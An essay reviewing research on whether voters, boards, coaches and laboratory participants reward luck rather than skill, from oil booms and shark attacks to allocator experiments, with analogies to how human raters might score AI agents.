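Luck matters most where it causes most of the variation in results, as in many Latin American countries. These countries depend on foreign capital and on exports of oil, metals or crops, so US interest rates and world commodity prices largely determine whether a president governs in good times. In *Representation in Volatile Economies*, Campello and Zucco find that these two factors largely explain presidents' popularity, election results and early departures from office in the region.

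Carlos Andrés Pérez governed Venezuela twice, first with good luck and then with bad. An oil boom coincided with the first term, from 1974 to 1979, and Pérez left office with high approval ratings. A decade later Pérez won again by promising to bring back the good times, but oil prices were now very low. After mass protests and two coup attempts, Pérez had to leave before the term ended. Venezuelans had seen the same president govern under two different oil prices, much like a repeated task under new conditions, but still did not adjust their expectations.

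The boom of the 2000s raised the popularity of leaders as different as Álvaro Uribe on the right in Colombia and Hugo Chávez on the left in Venezuela. If good policy had been the main cause, leaders with such different policies would probably not have become popular at the same time. The reversal after 2011 hurt leaders still in office, including Chávez and Ecuador's Rafael Correa.

Good luck also makes an incumbent's decisions look better than they are. In 2010 the *New York Times* praised a mayor in Peru for spending mining boom revenue on a new municipal university for 4,000 students, which already had an 11-storey building. By 2016 a Peruvian newspaper was reporting that the university existed only on paper. Campello and Zucco use the case to show how hard it is to tell farsighted investment from reckless spending during a boom.

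Specialist journalists recognised the luck but gave it little weight. *The Economist* put Brazil's rise on its cover in 2009 and asked in 2013 whether the country had "blown it". Its reports mentioned commodity prices and the slowdown in other emerging economies, but most of their explanations were domestic. Evidently, people can know about a shock and still not fully account for it when they judge outcomes.

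### Whether voters compare countries

Kayser and Peress (2012) judge voters more favourably in *Benchmarking across Borders*. They observe that voters often punish a government when its country's economy shrinks alone, but do so much less when many economies shrink together. They divided national growth into a part that countries share and a part specific to each country. The country-specific part had up to twice the effect on votes of national growth as a whole, and exceeded the effect of the shared part by even more.

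If this is right, voters roughly follow Holmström's advice to employers, which is to use other agents' results to estimate the conditions everyone faced. They may not need to look up foreign growth rates, because the news may already compare their country with others. The evidence on that point is thin. Hayes and colleagues note that Kayser and Peress tested it with a short run of data from one country.

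A little algebra shows why such studies are difficult to interpret. Suppose that the incumbent's reward depends on world growth and on the country's growth relative to the world:

reward = *a* × world growth + *c* × (national growth − world growth)

Rearranging the terms gives

reward = *c* × national growth + (*a* − *c*) × world growth

If voters look only at national growth, *a* equals *c*, because world growth affects their vote only through its effect on their own country. If they benchmark perfectly, *a* is zero. Evidence of benchmarking therefore requires *a* to be smaller than *c* by more than chance would produce, which means that, for a given rate of national growth, incumbents do worse when the rest of the world is growing faster. A positive *c* alone is not evidence of benchmarking, because voters who look only at national growth have one too.

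Leigh's published figures imply an *a* of 7 percentage points and a *c* of 3, so at the same rate of national growth, incumbents did better when other countries also prospered. Benchmarking predicts the opposite, which is what Kayser and Peress found. Errors in the growth figures make *c* look too small, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Later studies disagree on whether voters judge growth against an international or historical reference point. *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, by Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville, re-examined the claim and found little support for it. Aytaç (2018), in *Relative economic performance and the incumbent vote*, studied 475 elections in 62 countries over 40 years and found that incumbents gained votes when their economies did well compared with the country's recent past and with other countries, though comparison with other countries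 was not universal. Park (2023), in *How does economic openness affect the relative economic voting?*, argues that globalisation has strengthened the link between relative performance and the vote by giving people more information about other economies.

Comparing a country's performance with its own past does not remove luck. If export prices slumped under the previous government, an ordinary recovery will make the next government look skilful. Similarly, a rater who compares each of an agent's runs with the one before would overrate any run that followed a disaster.

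Comparison with other countries fails if people choose which countries to look at. For *Endogenous Benchmarking and Government Accountability* (2023), Becher, Brouard and Stegmueller ran survey experiments in France, Germany and the United Kingdom during the Covid-19 pandemic. People who could choose their own comparison tended to seek out information that fitted their existing view of the government. A government supporter, for example, could pick a country that had done worse than their own.

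An organisation can avoid this problem by choosing the comparison for people. *Worst of the Bunch* (Allen and Ahlstrom-Vij, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which people in the United Kingdom saw a chart of the country's very high number of Covid deaths, either alone or beside figures for European countries with fewer deaths. The comparison changed how people evaluated the government's performance. A developer could likewise show every rater the same set of comparable runs, chosen before anyone knew the results.

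Even when people use a fixed comparison, they can reward the wrong agent. In *Unmasking Accountability*, Hart and Matthews (2022) ran five simulated elections in which participants judged an incumbent whose competence was hard to see. Participants rewarded incumbents who outperformed a peer, whether or not those incumbents were competent. They generally did so even when clearer information about competence was available.

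### Income that the government did and did not cause

People may find it easier to assign responsibility for their own income than for national growth. A household knows whether its extra money came from a new welfare payment or from longer hours at work. In British survey data, changes in government transfers substantially affected which party people supported, while changes in earnings mattered much less.

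The comparison is imperfect because people on benefits and people with rising wages differ in other ways. *Is Pocketbook Voting Sensitive to Policy?* also points out that a study of a single policy cannot separate a reaction to the policy from a reaction to having more money. Asking people whom they hold responsible is no better, since their answers may be biased. The paper therefore links a large British survey panel from the 2010s to a computer model of taxes and benefits. The model calculates how much of the change in each household's disposable income came from policy, so the same voters' responses to that part and to the rest can be compared.

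Economic policy also affects wages and employment, so the remainder is only partly luck for the government. But a developer would want a separate estimate of how much raters' scores respond to each part of the result, and this method comes closer to that than national growth figures do.

### Executives' pay

An oil company's directors have more reason than voters to separate luck from skill, since they are paid to supervise the chief executive and can easily look up the oil price. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) examined the 51 largest US oil companies between 1977 and 1994. They estimated how much each company's performance moved with the oil price, then compared how pay responded to that part of performance and to performance in general. Hayes and colleagues, who borrowed the method to study elections, say the study found that pay was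 as sensitive to a dollar gained through luck as to any other dollar.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found the same pattern when they measured luck by exchange rates or industry-wide performance. Boards therefore did no better than the voters in Wolfers's oil states, although they had more information and a stronger duty to use it.

Poor judgement is only one possible reason why companies pay executives for luck. Better-governed companies did so less, which led Bertrand and Mullainathan to suspect that some chief executives control their own pay and take more when a good year makes it easier to justify. If so, nobody has misjudged the executive's contribution. Companies may also have to raise pay in an oil boom because competitors are offering more to anyone who can run an oil company. Some boards may also have deliberately let pay depend on the oil price, as Holmström advises.

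Later research confirms that executives are paid for luck but disagrees about whether bad luck lowers their pay as much as good luck raises it. In *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn (2006) found that executives gained more from good luck than they lost from bad. This fits the suspicion that executives influence their own pay, since they would want protection only from bad luck. Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen (2020) dispute the finding in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, reporting that pay responds about equally to good and bad luck. Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman (2020) returned to the oil industry in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?* and found that executives' pay still rose with the oil price.

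Voters may instead punish bad outcomes more than they reward good ones. Across more than 400 general elections, incumbents lost votes when growth fell below its long-run trend but did not clearly gain any when growth rose above it. If raters behaved like these voters, an agent would lose more from an unlucky failure than it gained from a lucky success, and training would push it towards cautious choices even when riskier ones were better on average.

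### Footballers and basketball coaches

Sport offers cleaner cases of luck than the economy does, because a ball can miss by a few centimetres for reasons no one controls. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the goalpost and bounced either in or out. They compared shots taken from similar places on the pitch, so the players in the two groups had performed almost equally well and differed mainly in whether they had scored.

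Among players whose shots hit the post, those whose shots went in received higher performance ratings, and their managers treated them more favourably in later decisions. Gauriot and Page describe this as a violation of the informativeness principle. Anyone who has seen the shot hit the post learns almost nothing more about the player's skill from the direction of the bounce.

The ratings are better evidence of misjudgement than the managers' decisions are. A goal may give a player confidence, so choosing that player for the next match could be sensible. But confidence gained after the shot can't have improved the shot, so it doesn't justify rating the shot more highly. The higher rating could still be defensible if it is meant to record what the player achieved rather than how well the player performed. A developer can prevent this ambiguity by telling raters which of the two to score.

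In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price (2015) compared what professional basketball coaches did after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the margin was too small to be useful evidence of how well the team had played. They also did so when they should have expected to lose, and when the loss was due to things outside the team's control.

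A coach should learn little from a narrow loss. Suppose the coach's estimate of the team's strength is typically wrong by 4 points, and luck typically moves the final margin by 12. The variances are 16 and 144, so the Bayesian weight on the margin is 16/(16 + 144), or 0.1. Losing by one point instead of winning by one changes the margin by 2 points, so it should change the coach's estimate by only 0.2 points. Coaches reacted as though a loss contained information beyond the score.

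A training signal that records only success or failure works in a similar way. A shipment scores 1 if it arrives a minute before the deadline and 0 if it arrives a minute after, and the agent learns as much from that difference as from the difference between a perfect run and a complete failure. Giving raters the exact arrival time would help only if they used it better than the coaches used the final margin.

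Managers and coaches are experts, and their mistakes can lose them matches. The sports results therefore suggest that hiring expert raters will not remove the effect of luck from their scores. This is only a prediction about people who rate AI output, because they may judge a stranger's work more calmly than a coach judges a team that has just lost.

### Several explanations for the same pattern

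These records show that luck affects re-election, pay and ratings, and in several cases by how much. They show much less about why. For example, several explanations fit the evidence from the oil states equally well.

Voters may not know how much of their state's growth comes from oil. Alternatively, they may learn from a fall in the oil price which governors had saved nothing, which is the kind of learning AJPS describes.

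Lucky income can also change what an incumbent does. A rise in the oil price brings the state more revenue, which the governor can use to cut taxes or build roads. Voters who reward the governor for the roads are responding to a real decision, although they may forget that another governor with the same money could have built them too.

A windfall can also change what voters want. When shale drilling brought a boom to parts of seven US states, incumbents there did not benefit in general. Republicans gained votes, and voting changed only where the local incumbent was a Democrat. Gratitude for good times would have helped incumbents of both parties. More likely, people who now lived near drilling preferred the party they thought friendlier to it, which has nothing to do with judging past performance.

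Most of these explanations don't apply to shots that hit the goalpost. The evaluators could see the shot, they learned nothing about the player from the bounce, and it gave the player no budget to spend on them. Rewarding the player for a lucky bounce is therefore close to pure outcome bias, but even here the records don't show what the evaluators were thinking. They may have believed the goal showed skill, or known it was luck and rewarded it anyway.

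Campello and Zucco ran survey experiments to test whether telling people about the outside forces that affect a president's results changes how they judge the president. The information changed the judgements only of politically sophisticated people, and only slightly. Campello and Zucco suggest that good or bad times shape people's feelings about the president before they receive the information. They cite psychological research which finds that preventing a bias is easier than correcting it, and so prefer fiscal rules that save money in booms and spend it in slumps, because voters then feel less of the shock. The closest equivalent for a rater would be to score the agent's decision before learning how it turned out.

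## Disasters, weather and irrelevant events in election results

It is hard to know how much an incumbent could have done about an economic slump, but easier to judge this for disasters and other sudden events. A government can prepare for a flood and send help afterwards, but it can do little about a drought, less about a shark attack and nothing about a football result. Voters who allow for luck should respond to how the government handled an event, and ignore events it could do nothing about.

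### Relief and preparedness

Governments can spend money preparing for disasters, for example on flood barriers and stronger buildings, or on relief afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared both kinds of spending with US election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. In data from 1988 to 2004, doubling relief payments before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by about half a percentage point on average.

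Healy and Malhotra also estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Voters reward presidents for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, and Healy and Malhotra conclude that this leads governments to spend too little on preparedness.

The half-point estimate is open to doubt because presidents influence where relief goes. If they send more to places where their party is already gaining support, relief will seem to win votes the party would have won anyway.

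When voters ignore preparedness, they fail to credit the incumbent for something the incumbent did, which is the reverse of misattribution. If a flood barrier holds, there is no damage for voters to notice, and the first flood may not come until another president is in office.

A shipping agent that checks the forecast faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose a storm threatens one shipment in a hundred, and that shipment arrives on time only if the agent checks the forecast. If 90 per cent of shipments arrive on time without the check, 91 per cent arrive on time with it. Outcome-based feedback rewards the check, but so rarely that a developer would need roughly 7,000 shipments with it and 7,000 without it to be reasonably confident of the difference. A simulator with more storms would show the difference in fewer shipments. Feedback from raters who read the whole record might be worse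 than feedback based only on arrival times if the raters preferred an agent that missed the warning and then organised an impressive rescue.

### Whom voters blame after a disaster

In the United States, a governor can ask the president to declare a disaster, which releases federal aid, and the president can refuse. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, used this division of roles to find out whom voters hold responsible. Voters punished both presidents and governors for severe weather damage but reacted much more strongly to how each responded. When a president refused a governor's request, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

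The governor's gain is hard to explain as blind punishment, because voters punishing any incumbent for their losses would have punished the governor too. These voters apparently knew, or learned from the news, who had asked for help and who had refused it.

Healy and Malhotra found a similar pattern for tornadoes in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* (2010). The president's party lost votes when tornadoes destroyed property but not when they killed people, and mainly in places where the president had not declared a disaster. A tornado's path is close to random, so the damage is almost no evidence about the president, but a missing declaration might be. The result for deaths is hard to explain if voters punish suffering itself. Property damage may affect more voters, or people may expect federal help with rebuilding.

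*Do voters demand responsive governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2012) compared rainfall, relief and election results in India, where many incomes depend on the monsoon. Ruling parties lost votes when the rains were bad. They lost fewer when their governments responded vigorously, but a typical relief effort won back only a small part of the loss. Voters seemed to respond only to weather and relief in the year before the election, and governments gave more relief in election years.

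If raters behave like these voters, showing them how an agent responded to a storm will reduce the penalty they give for a late shipment but not remove it. They may penalise even an agent that did everything possible.

### Drought and flood

For *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels studied the effect of the weather itself by comparing US presidential election results with records of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century. They estimate that the president's party lost between about 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points of the vote because of drought and flood, enough to decide a close state.

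The effect varied greatly over the century. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) repeat their conclusion that voters "punish most of the time" and add that distress is especially likely in areas that depend on farming and ranching. City residents may barely notice a dry summer.

Some voters who turn against incumbents in a drought may not be making a mistake, because they can learn from the drought whether their government had built reservoirs. In Ashworth and colleagues' model, voters similarly learn from a hurricane about their government's preparation.

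Two other disasters, plagues of locusts and the 1918 influenza pandemic, seem to have had no effect on elections. Achen and Bartels explain that people's pain rarely affects votes unless politicians or organised groups turn it into a political problem, and that nobody explicitly blamed the incumbents for these disasters. Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, object that this makes the theory too easy to confirm. Achen and Bartels criticise voters both for punishing presidents over drought and for not punishing them over influenza, so it is unclear how voters could have looked competent.

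The objection is a good one unless someone measures blame separately from votes. A researcher could count the newspaper articles that blamed the president for each disaster, use those counts to predict which disasters should affect votes, and only then look at the election results.

### The shark attacks of 1916

In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, two off the coast and two in an inland creek. Most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, so the deaths caused a national panic. Hotels and guest houses along the shore reported about three quarters of their rooms empty in the middle of the season. President Woodrow Wilson authorised using the Coast Guard against the sharks, as Spalding (2026) recounts in *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?*, but some people still blamed him for not solving the problem.

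Wilson stood for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels compared the four New Jersey counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of the state. They adjusted for Wilson's share of the vote in 1912 and for the influence of party machines, local organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes. Wilson did 3.2 percentage points worse in the beach counties than predicted. In Ocean County, one of the four, the beach towns swung against him by about 10 points more than towns a few miles inland. For comparison, Herbert Hoover lost 12 points of New Jersey's vote in the landslide of 1932, during the Great Depression.

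Fowler and Hall began by asking whether shark attacks affect presidential elections in general. They collected all 97 fatal attacks on record in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and estimated

effect = change in the incumbent party's vote in counties with an attack − change in the same state's other counties

The average effect was a loss of half a percentage point for the incumbent party, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. There were ten versions of the test, some of which counted only attacks in an election year or treated a state's whole coast as affected. Six versions showed a loss for the incumbent party and four showed a gain. One result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist would have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10)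 of producing at least one such result.

Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed shark attacks in general change votes. They argue that the 1916 attacks mattered because they destroyed a summer's income and people blamed the president, neither of which happens after a typical attack. This is a fair answer to the test of 97 attacks, but it makes the 1916 case less useful as an example of an irrelevant event. A hotel owner who lost the season's takings and thought Wilson had neglected the danger was making a judgement, possibly a bad one, about the government's conduct.

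Fowler and Hall also argue that a case requiring such a rare combination of circumstances reveals little about voters in general. Achen and Bartels reply that what matters is how many elections are affected by events outside politicians' control, not how many of those events affect an election. Even if most irrelevant events have no effect, most elections could still include one that does. But the evidence for this view has to come from droughts and economic shocks, because politically important shark attacks are too rare to provide it.

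### Counties, towns and one borough

The rest of the dispute concerns New Jersey in 1916, where the result depends on how one groups 21 counties. Fowler and Hall changed the county model in several ways. Achen and Bartels tried their own alternatives, which are in the last two rows of the table.

| Version of the county model | Change in Wilson's vote (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
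| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, without Essex County | −3.2 | Yes |
| Essex County included | −3.4 | Yes |
| Only the two counties with attacks count as affected | −2.8 | No |
| All coastal counties count as affected | −2.1 | No |
| No allowance for party machines | −2.3 | No |
| Machine counties from a list for the 1960s | −2.1 | No |
| Allowance for immigrant population instead of machines | −3.3 | Yes |
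| Allowance for urban counties instead of machines | −3.5 | Yes |

Every version gives a loss of between 2 and 3.5 points, so the estimate is fairly stable. Achen and Bartels have good historical reasons for several of their choices. The coastal counties include Hudson, whose waterfront had docks and warehouses instead of resorts. In Essex, the Democratic boss had already turned against Wilson by 1912, which makes that year a poor baseline there. They add that the versions without a significant result generally fit the election worse, and a poor fit makes any estimate less precise.

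Fowler and Hall then ran 396 combinations of choices. The loss was smaller than in the original in 91 per cent of them, and not statistically significant in 74 per cent. The test was less varied than these figures make it look, because the combinations consist of 18 basic models, each run 22 times with a different county, or none, left out.

The comparison of towns is more fragile because each of the two beach towns with attacks had fewer than 300 voters. Both moved against Wilson by more than 8 points, but about two dozen people in each town could have produced a swing of that size. Wilson gained votes in the two inland municipalities where sharks also killed people. Achen and Bartels had excluded those municipalities because they had no beach trade to lose and their electorates had grown considerably.

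More than half of the estimated effect in Ocean County depends on whether the analysis includes Seaside Park, a borough where 90 people voted in 1916. Achen and Bartels left it out because they believed it had split in two since 1912. Fowler and Hall found that its legal boundaries had not changed. When they included it, the estimated loss fell from 12.8 points to 5.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

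Achen and Bartels then looked into where people had voted. Seaside Heights, next to Seaside Park, became a borough in 1913. Until then it had legally belonged to a mainland township whose only polling place was more than 11 miles away by two trains. Its residents collected their mail and sent their children to school in Seaside Park, and Achen and Bartels conclude that they voted there too. When Seaside Heights became independent, the number of votes in Seaside Park fell and the Democratic share rose by 10 points, as expected if a group of mostly Republican voters had left. This is convincing evidence for excluding Seaside Park.

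The Ocean County result doesn't settle whether beach towns turned against Wilson, because Ocean is only one of four beach counties. When Fowler and Hall compared 67 towns across all four, the beach towns moved 0.4 points towards Wilson relative to the inland towns behind them, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Achen and Bartels question how Fowler and Hall classified towns as beach or inland in the other three counties, and decline to assess the result without more detail. But if the shark attacks had reduced Wilson's vote by 10 points in beach towns generally, the comparison should have shown some drop even with a few towns misclassified.

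### Whether the shore would have swung anyway

A p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. Achen and Bartels calculated a p-value of about 0.01 for the 3.2-point loss in the beach counties, treating each county as a separate piece of evidence. But votes in neighbouring counties on the same shore may shift together for reasons unrelated to the shark attacks.

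Fowler and Hall checked how often this happens by running placebo tests, which repeat an analysis in cases where the supposed cause was absent. They compared coastal counties with the rest of the state in 593 presidential contests in individual coastal states, all without a fatal shark attack in that election cycle or the one before. The difference was larger than 3.2 points in 32 per cent of these contests, so they put the p-value for New Jersey at about 0.32.

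A simple calculation shows how a shared swing could make so much difference. The original estimate has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 1 point, so a loss of 3.2 points looks very unlikely to be chance. Suppose, however, that the shore counties also share a swing of typically 3 points in any election. The standard error is then

√(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 points

and Wilson's loss is no larger than a typical chance error, with a p-value of about 0.31. Adding more counties from the same shore would not help much, just as a hundred shipments to the same closed port reveal little more about an agent than one does.

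Achen and Bartels object that these tests are not true placebos, because anyone who knows American politics expects the Gulf coast of Texas to differ from inland Texas, and New York City from the rest of its state. Fowler and Hall did not adjust for such differences or for the number of coastal counties in each state. These are good reasons to think 0.32 is too high for New Jersey. The figure also includes swings in both directions, although the theory predicts only a loss. Achen and Bartels calculate from the same tests that a statistically significant loss would occur by chance about one time in seven.

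But one in seven is still much weaker evidence than one in a hundred. Achen and Bartels complain that their critics never say what else could have turned shore voters against Wilson in 1916. A p-value has to allow for causes nobody has identified, though. Trying different control variables can't fully do this when every version of the analysis compares mostly the same few counties in the same election.

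Fowler and Hall suspect that the unusual year was 1912, when Theodore Roosevelt ran as a third candidate and split the Republican vote. Achen and Bartels respond that 1912 no longer stands out once analysts give populous counties more weight. Spalding doubts that anyone will ever know whether the shark attacks reduced Wilson's vote, but *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) re-examines the attacks, along with their effect on tourism. It is plausible that Wilson lost some votes in the beach counties, given how much money people there lost, but researchers cannot distinguish such a loss from an ordinary regional swing using the county results.

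### College football

A football result is a much clearer example of an irrelevant event, since it costs most voters no income and nobody blames the president for it. In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) compared election results in the home counties of major US college football teams with the teams' latest results. A win in the ten days before an election raised the incumbent party's vote by about 1.6 percentage points in contests for president, senator and governor. Games played after the election were not associated with the vote in this way, and the effect remained when the researchers used betting odds to isolate unexpected wins.

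In a survey during the 2009 college basketball tournament, unexpected wins raised approval of the president. The effect disappeared among people who heard the scores from the researchers before giving their opinion. A likely explanation is that winning improved people's mood, which they discounted once they noticed its cause.

In *College football, elections, and false-positive results in observational research*, Fowler and Montagnes (2015) accepted that the research linking college football results to votes used a credible design, but concluded that the link was probably a coincidence. If football really changed votes, the effect should be largest where people care most about it. Instead, they found that it was larger in counties with less interest in college football, and just as large in parts of the state outside the team's home county and when the incumbent was not standing again. Professional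 football is more popular than college football, but its results had no detectable effect on elections.

In another test, Fowler and Montagnes looked at counties that voted on the same day for two offices held by different parties, such as a Democratic governor and a Republican senator. If a football win puts people in a good mood and they reward incumbents, both should gain. A local swing towards the Democrats would instead help the governor and hurt the senator, so comparing the two contests separates the effect of football from the swing. The two researchers did not find the football effect in these elections.

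Healy, Malhotra and Mo replied that critics should weigh all of their evidence together, including the survey. In *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, the political science site Good Authority took Fowler and Montagnes's work as a sign that voters are less "irrational and emotional" than people sometimes claim, but mentioned later research that found some short-term changes in attitudes. The two findings are compatible, because a mood change lasting a few days can show up in a survey but be too brief or too small to change a vote.

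In *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, Graham, Huber, Malhotra and Mo (2023) repeated earlier studies using principles from open science, a movement for making research easier to check. Each study's findings held up in some areas but not in others. Fowler and Montagnes responded with *Distinguishing between False Positives and Genuine Results*, and Graham and colleagues replied in *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* This exchange shifted the argument from football to what counts as a successful replication.

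We would expect mixed results from a small effect, but also from many tests of an effect that doesn't exist. If a true effect is twice its standard error, a repeat study of the same size will find a statistically significant result only about half the time. A failure or success in any one area is therefore weak evidence about whether the football effect is real. Experiments that decide a payment by lottery are a better way to study pure luck.

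### What this means for raters

The evidence gets weaker as events get further from anything the government could influence. There is fairly good evidence that voters respond to relief in both the United States and India, and that they respond to weather that costs them money. The shark result could reflect a regional swing, and the football result could be a coincidence.

Published estimates are no smaller for irrelevant events than for weather. The estimated effect of football, 1.6 points, is slightly larger than the highest estimate for drought and flood, and the estimated effect of shark attacks is about twice that of football. The true effects of football and shark attacks could still be tiny. An estimate with a standard error of 1 point has to reach about 2 points to be statistically significant, so if researchers publish only significant results, a true effect of 0.3 points will appear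 in print as about 2 points or more. Fowler and Hall suspect this kind of selection, since nobody knows how many other irrelevant events researchers tested and found to have no effect. The shark and football estimates are therefore a poor guide to how far an irrelevant event might move a rater's score.

The election findings give little reason to expect events outside the task to have a large effect on how people score AI agents. A rater whose team lost last night may mark an agent down, but such effects should largely average out, because raters support different teams and have their bad days at different times. In the football studies, by contrast, many voters in a county supported the same team.

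The prediction that raters will blame an agent when a storm delays a shipment is much less affected. The delay is part of the result the rater has to judge, the customer is worse off, and the agent is the obvious one to blame. Achen and Bartels consider harm and blame necessary for voters to punish an incumbent, and a late shipment involves both. The closest comparisons are therefore Indian rainfall, imported growth and the footballers whose shots hit the post, rather than college football.

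None of these studies involved people rating AI, and election data can't show how much raters would mark an AI down for a storm. A developer could measure this in a simulator by choosing at random, in each run, which shipments a storm hits, then comparing the scores raters give the same decisions with and without a storm.

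## Laboratory experiments on people who judge by results

Laboratory experiments can separate luck from everything else that happens in an election year. An experimenter can assign luck by lottery, tell the judges exactly what it was and pay them for judging well. If the judges still reward luck, it can't be because they didn't know about it.

### The allocator game

Political scientists were late to start running such experiments. Hart and Matthews searched the field's journals in 2022 and found only 34 articles with experimental tests of retrospective voting. Most of those that varied performance gave participants a summary, such as that the economy had got much worse over the past year, so participants did not have to form a judgement from a series of results themselves. Hart and Matthews single out one earlier study that did require this, *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*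 by Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012).

Each participant in that study receives payments from a computer "allocator". The computer draws the allocator's type, a hidden number between 950 and 1,450 that never changes. In each round the allocator pays a number of tokens that varies around its type with a standard deviation of 400. Participants later exchange their tokens for cash. After 16 rounds, the participant chooses whether to keep the allocator for another 16 or replace it with a new one drawn at random.

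The best strategy is to average all 16 payments and keep the allocator if the average is above 1,200, the middle of the range. Luck typically moves a single payment by 400 tokens but the average of 16 payments by only 100. Someone who follows this strategy will correctly keep an above-average allocator or replace a below-average one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for someone who counts only the last four payments.

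Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether voters judge badly because politics is complicated or because people are bad at this kind of judgement. Their game is closer to paid rating than an election is, since participants see every result and earn more if they judge well. But it resembles only outcome-based rating, because the allocator makes no decisions that anyone could inspect.

In their lottery experiment, Huber and colleagues had 1,003 participants play this game and also take part in a lottery, in which they won tokens, lost tokens or got nothing. The researchers told them twice that the lottery had nothing to do with the allocator, but 79 per cent of winners kept their allocator, compared with 70 per cent of those who got nothing and 66 per cent of losers.

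If the three groups were about the same size, the 13-point gap between winners and losers is almost four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gap comes from the winners, who kept the allocator 9 points more often than people who got nothing. Losers kept it 4 points less often than people who got nothing, which could be chance. All three groups also replaced too few allocators. The best strategy would replace about half of them, because half are below average.

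A regional swing might explain the results of the football and shark studies, but it can't explain this result, because chance alone decided who won. Huber and colleagues ran a replication, comprehension checks and a version with doubled stakes, and still concluded that people have a limited ability to judge by past results, even in a very simple setting.

An unexpected tax refund is roughly a rater's equivalent of the lottery. Its effect, like that of a football result, should mostly average out across raters. The lottery experiment doesn't show how raters would treat a storm that delays the shipment they are judging.

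The other two experiments concern how much weight people give to recent payments, and their statistical evidence is weaker. In one, participants learned either early or late that they would have to decide whether to keep the allocator. Those who learned late gave more weight to the latest payments, probably because they had seen no reason to keep track before. In the other, Huber and colleagues asked some participants how satisfied they were and others what the average payment had been. The question about satisfaction made people rely more on recent payments.

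Both results suggest easy precautions for a developer who asks raters for one verdict on a long run of work. The developer can tell raters at the start that they will be asked for a verdict, and can ask them how the agent did on average before asking whether they are satisfied.

### The factory game

Hart and Matthews kept the structure of this game in the eleven experiments of *Quality Control* but replaced the allocator with a factory worker, and they reached a more favourable view of people's judgement. *Supplemental Materials Quality Control* (Hart and Matthews, 2023) gives the rules. A worker's average output is between 950 and 1,450 units a week, with every value equally likely, and output varies around that average over the 16 weeks for reasons beyond the worker's control.

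Between 2018 and 2022, 7,309 people recruited online completed one of the experiments, typically in just over five minutes. They earned a base payment of 30 or 40 cents and a bonus averaging about 67 cents. In the basic game the bonus was a dollar for every 60,000 units, so replacing a worker who made 1,000 units a week with an average one earned the participant only about 5 cents more. Participants therefore had little financial reason to think hard, although the game was simple enough that many judged sensibly anyway.

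Participants tended to keep productive workers and replace unproductive ones, even though nobody summarised the figures for them or suggested what counted as good. Like the other research team, Hart and Matthews found a clear recency bias. Participants had no good reason to give the last weeks extra weight, because a worker's average never changed in this game and the rules said that it typically would not.

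They disagree on whether people blame the agent for things the agent did not cause. Hart and Matthews tested this by adding a coworker to the simulated elections they first reported in *Unmasking Accountability*. In one version, the coworker starts in week 1 and the incumbent, the worker the participant has to judge, joins in week 9. From then on, the participant sees only the factory's total output and has to work out the incumbent's share. In another version, the coworker leaves after eight weeks and the incumbent takes over, so the participant sees the incumbent's output directly.

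The table shows how much the chance of keeping the incumbent changed, in percentage points, when either the incumbent or the coworker was 100 units a week more productive. In some versions, participants could choose performance reports to read before deciding, and in others Hart and Matthews assigned them one.

| What participants saw | Number of participants | Incumbent 100 units better | Coworker 100 units better |
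| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 849 | +7.6 | −3.1 |
| Total output, choice of reports | 473 | +10.6 | −7.3 |
| Total output, one assigned report | 894 | +10.7 | −4.5 |
| Total output, with two coworkers | 550 | +6.4 | −1.1 (could be chance) |
| Incumbent's own output | 368 | +12.3 | −5.8 |
| Incumbent's own output, choice of reports | 247 | +13.7 | −8.0 |
| Incumbent's own output, one assigned report | 482 | +15.6 | −4.7 |

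Every coworker effect is negative, which means participants marked the incumbent down for having a good coworker. If they had credited the incumbent with everything the factory produced, the coworker effect would have equalled the incumbent effect in the first four rows, and if they had removed the coworker's share exactly, it would have been zero.

Hart and Matthews reasonably take this as evidence against blind retrospection and for benchmarking. But the benchmarking was a mistake. Participants already knew from the rules how productive workers usually were, so to judge the incumbent they needed the coworker's output only to subtract it from the total. In the last three rows, the coworker had left, so there was nothing to subtract. Since the incumbent doesn't choose the coworker, participants who rewarded or punished the incumbent for how good the previous coworker had been were misattributing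 luck to the incumbent.

If raters behave the same way, an AI agent that replaces a very good earlier version will get lower scores than an equally good agent that replaces a poor one. A developer could guard against this by giving raters a fixed standard. However, the assigned reports in the table suggest that extra information would not remove the effect entirely.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hart and Matthews never gave participants a gain or loss from outside the factory, so they did not test the lottery result. A better coworker did raise the participant's own bonus, but when the two worked side by side, a coworker who was 100 units a week better earned the participant only 1.6 cents over the whole game, which is probably too little to make anyone more generous. People may well be able to separate two workers' output and still judge both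 more kindly after winning a lottery.

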